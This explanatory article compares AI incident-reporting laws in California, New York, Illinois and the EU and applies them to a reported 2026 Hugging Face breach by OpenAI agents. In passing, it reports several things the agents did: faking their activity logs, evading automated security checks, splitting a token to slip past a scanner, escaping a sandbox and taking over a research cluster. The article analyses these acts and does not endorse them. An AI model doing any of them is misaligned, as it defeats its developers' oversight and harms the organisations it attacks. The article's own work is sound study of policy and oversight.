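The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is a death or injury after somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The second is a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model. The third is a catastrophe, meaning that a model materially contributed to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of such a catastrophe, even if no harm results.

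New York's RAISE Act (in its final form, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) and Illinois's SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same definition. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm.

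| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What to report | Critical safety incidents | The same | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
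| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a finding or reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
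| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | The same | The same | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Employee protection | For staff who manage the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act itself | The same as California | EU whistleblower law |

The Illinois starting date comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which supplies software to governments, because the Act's reporting section doesn't give one. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

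The states also count the reporting deadline from different points. In California, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that puts off investigating a warning may also put off its deadline. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Staff there can't delay the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion, though they can still avoid learning the facts.

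A report can be very short. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Officials reading such a report on the Hugging Face breach might not have learned that OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue after an alert. Developers can amend a report later, so a company can correct a first explanation that turns out to be wrong, as Anthropic's did.

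Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the state fines for failing to report apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Even for those companies the fines are low. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in delays and lost customers, and discovery of an unreported incident would cost the same $10 million plus the maximum fine. By the earlier reporting inequality, a $1 million fine makes reporting cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 91%. A $3 million fine lowers that threshold to 77%. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million, which lowers it to below 2%. These are maximum fines, and the actual ones could be much lower.

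Confidentiality makes reporting less risky, because competitors and journalists can't get the report through a records request. But in Illinois the report goes to the attorney general, who also enforces the law, and in New York the office that receives it has to consider passing it on to the attorney general. Pilots who report ordinary mistakes to NASA don't have to worry that their reports will be used against them.

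Lawyers describe part of these laws as a safe harbour, which saves a developer some duplicate paperwork but doesn't reduce any penalty for the failure itself. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site, California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own reporting rules. Illinois also requires the federal rule to match its requirements for risk assessments and outside audits.

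### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had been less certain in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They point out that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and that the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. That leaves deception, which the law covers only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk through its conduct.

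Arnold and Llerena found the evidence of deception inconclusive because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task, and outsiders didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence published after the August hearing strengthens the case for deception. According to Mission Local, investigators from METR and Redwood found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and faking a log is close to what most people mean by deception. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, in The Next Web, reports that the agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid people.

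The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. The law's text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed this one to test the agents' hacking skill, not to make them deceive the company or attack an outsider. Mission Local summarises the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, but that reading would let developers leave almost anything that went wrong during testing unreported.

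Arnold and Llerena consider catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited losses falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and both occurred here. The breach could therefore demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe without having come close to one. Damage on that scale must also be foreseeable, however, and the break-in alone may not establish that. The state's position is defensible, though weaker than it was on the day of the hearing.

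The reporting deadline would also have depended on the date of discovery. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files, California's deadline would have been 4 August. If it should have recognised an incident on 27 June, when staff traced the agents' message board, the deadline would have been 12 July, during the main intrusion. A 72-hour rule would have moved that deadline to 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion began, and officials might then have asked why the evaluation was still running. However, staff probably didn't yet have the evidence of deception that would have made a report compulsory.

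This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the rule. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has increased, until somebody investigates. Reports are supposed to prompt that investigation, but the law requires a report only after the developer has answered both questions.

In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion depends partly on which model did the damage. The Next Web explains that the duty to report begins once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that it never released. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before release. One of its recitals exempts models used purely internally, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. OpenAI might still have had to report it because GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model,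 also took part, but only if the breach counted as serious. Stolen credentials and copied code don't fit easily under "serious harm to property", but the code of practice has a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so some breaches are evidently meant to qualify.

### Whether a monitor's stop is reportable

Most stops fall outside all of these rules because the monitor prevented the harm. The deception category is a possible exception. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" its developer's controls, and the text does not require the attempt to succeed. OpenAI's long-running model arguably met this condition when, during ordinary work, it disguised the halves of an authentication token to get past a scanner. If a monitor had blocked the attempt, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk,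 and one split token is unlikely to meet that threshold.

If only completed harm counts as an incident, successful stops leave no public record, and other developers can't learn from them. But operators can improve their record by stopping fewer actions if every stop counts. Suppose two operators' AI systems each attempt 100 harmful actions a year, and each operator later discovers one in five of the attempts its monitor missed.

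| | Operator with the better monitor | Operator with the worse monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts stopped | 90 | 50 |
| Harmful attempts missed | 10 | 50 |
| Missed attempts discovered later | 2 | 10 |
| Reports if only completed harm counts | 2 | 10 |
| Reports if stops count too | 92 | 60 |

Counting stops makes the better monitor look worse. False positives would distort the count further, since about 49 of every 50 stops were wrong at the laxer setting in the earlier worked example. Counting only completed harm ranks the two monitors correctly, but an operator that never searched for missed failures would report none and look best.

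An authority could ask for details of the most serious stops without ranking operators by how many stops they report. It would also need to know how many actions each monitor checked and how the monitor performed on hidden tests, so that it could tell whether a low number of stops reflected a safer agent or a laxer threshold. None of the three state laws requires developers to report this information. They do require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer could mention blocked attempts in that summary but is not required to.

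### What followed disclosure

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, 15 states told it to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, according to The Next Web. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and issued a subpoena in September, then sued on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

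In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, so a company can be sued over a failure it didn't have to report. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI had described several such signs in its August report, and this disclosure may have helped the state build its case. McGregor believes this risk discourages companies from writing detailed accounts.

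Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he alleges that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that he accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had been open about its investigation. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he adds that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

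One of Bonta's allegations is that an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. He says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours. If that is true, then two months after the Hugging Face breach OpenAI still had a monitor that could raise an alarm without stopping the run.

California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted a violation for each person OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants an order forcing OpenAI to test its models safely, and complying could easily cost more than the fines. In the reporting inequality, such an order works like the loss from a halt.

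Anthropic faced Casar's letters after its own disclosure in July, but the state investigations that Reuters mentions concern OpenAI's models. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers several AI companies, so it isn't clearly a response to any one disclosure.

Comparing the two companies doesn't show that Anthropic's way of disclosing did it less harm, because OpenAI had many more known incidents and its agents' attack on Hugging Face was much larger than anything Anthropic reported. Neither case shows what happens to a company that keeps quiet, because researchers can't study failures that nobody has discovered. The Hugging Face breach was also likely to come out anyway, so OpenAI would probably have faced an investigation even if it had said nothing. The court's reasoning may affect other companies more than the lawsuit itself does. They may decide that detailed admissions are dangerous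 if the court punishes only unsafe testing, but partial disclosure becomes more dangerous if it punishes the gap between 27 incidents and 80.

### Proposals to widen the duty to report

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking or biology, and security failures. Loss of control or theft of a model would require a report even if no harm resulted. "Unexpected" is vague, though, and unclear definitions were a major reason hospital staff filed so few reports. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to clarify the rules as they learn more.

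New York's regulator has such a power and may consider adding reporting requirements. California's SB 53 is less flexible than Governor Gavin Newsom's office suggests. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was designed to adapt to evolving threats, but the yearly review it requires covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

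OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare breach. Because of the word "could", it might even cover attempts that a monitor stopped. It would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because the victim was not a third party.

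Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, welcomed the request but pointed out that OpenAI had not supported SB 53 before it became law. The journalist Pranav Dixit suggested that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its unreleased models are. Neither criticism shows that the change would be harmful. California's emergency office has a more practical concern, that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

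None of the three state laws requires a developer to notify organisations attacked by its model. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and a confidential report to an American state would not have helped the agency fix its website. A separate duty to warn victims would address this. Its deadline could be shorter than the full report's, because victims mainly need to know how the intruder got in.

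### Leniency, recipients and employees

Arnold and Llerena propose letting developers submit anonymous or combined reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. This is milder protection than a safe harbour. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments. Without such standards, a developer can avoid reporting by assessing less if only assessments lead to reports, as Pfaff and Sanchirico's model predicts.

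A full safe harbour could make developers less careful, and the organisations their agents attacked may reasonably object. An AI authority could exclude gross negligence, as Denmark does, but it would have to decide what counts as negligence in a field with few settled standards. Anonymity is also harder to provide than in aviation. Few companies train models this large, so readers could often guess which one an incident involved. The anonymised yearly summaries that all three states plan to produce will have the same problem.

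Developers could report to an independent body that has no power to punish anyone, as pilots do with NASA. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports are of little use if they stay with a state agency that lacks the authority to act on them, and they want states to share reports with the federal government and allied countries. Wider sharing makes a report more useful but leaves the developer less sure who will read it. As a compromise, the body that receives a report could share the technical details and withhold the developer's name.

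Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for most events and rapid notice only for the worst. This gives staff time to contain an incident before they write about it, and removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a model's release. Periodic reports would suit near misses but can be too slow for warnings. A quarterly report could easily have mentioned the alert of 27 June only after the break-in two weeks later. If periodic reports are easy to file, they could also bury serious cases among trivial ones, as in Takáts's example.

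California and Illinois protect employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the reporting law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who found a problem while doing other work would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which may not help if the problem isn't illegal. Staff at an outside contractor such as Irregular, which built Anthropic's test environments, are not the developer's employees. Extending the protection to them would make it harder for a company to keep a failure quiet, but it would also bring in complaints from people who know only some of the facts.

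### Outside evaluators and audits

Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a failure before managers decide whether to disclose it. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the lawsuit OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. This raises the chance of discovery in the reporting inequality, provided the evaluators can see the monitors' logs and speak publicly without the company's permission. Calvin complained that the outside report on the Hugging Face breach, which left out OpenAI's own response by agreement, contained little about the company's organisational failures.

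A legal requirement would make it harder for a company to set such limits. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit within 30 days. But it still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

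The Illinois audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks, not the section on reporting incidents. But a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. An auditor could therefore check a sample of alerts to see whether staff dismissed any they should have escalated, though the law doesn't specifically require this.

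SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they don't regret opposing the bill, and Khanna prefers federal regulation. Reuters reports that some federal legislators have proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models.

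The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so ignoring it breaks no law, but a public promise can still have legal consequences. Bonta's consumer protection claim rests partly on what OpenAI told the public about its testing, and SB 53 forbids large developers from making misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks. A company that publicly said it followed the accord but didn't might face a similar claim. That risk gives companies a reason either to keep the promise or to make it as vague as possible.
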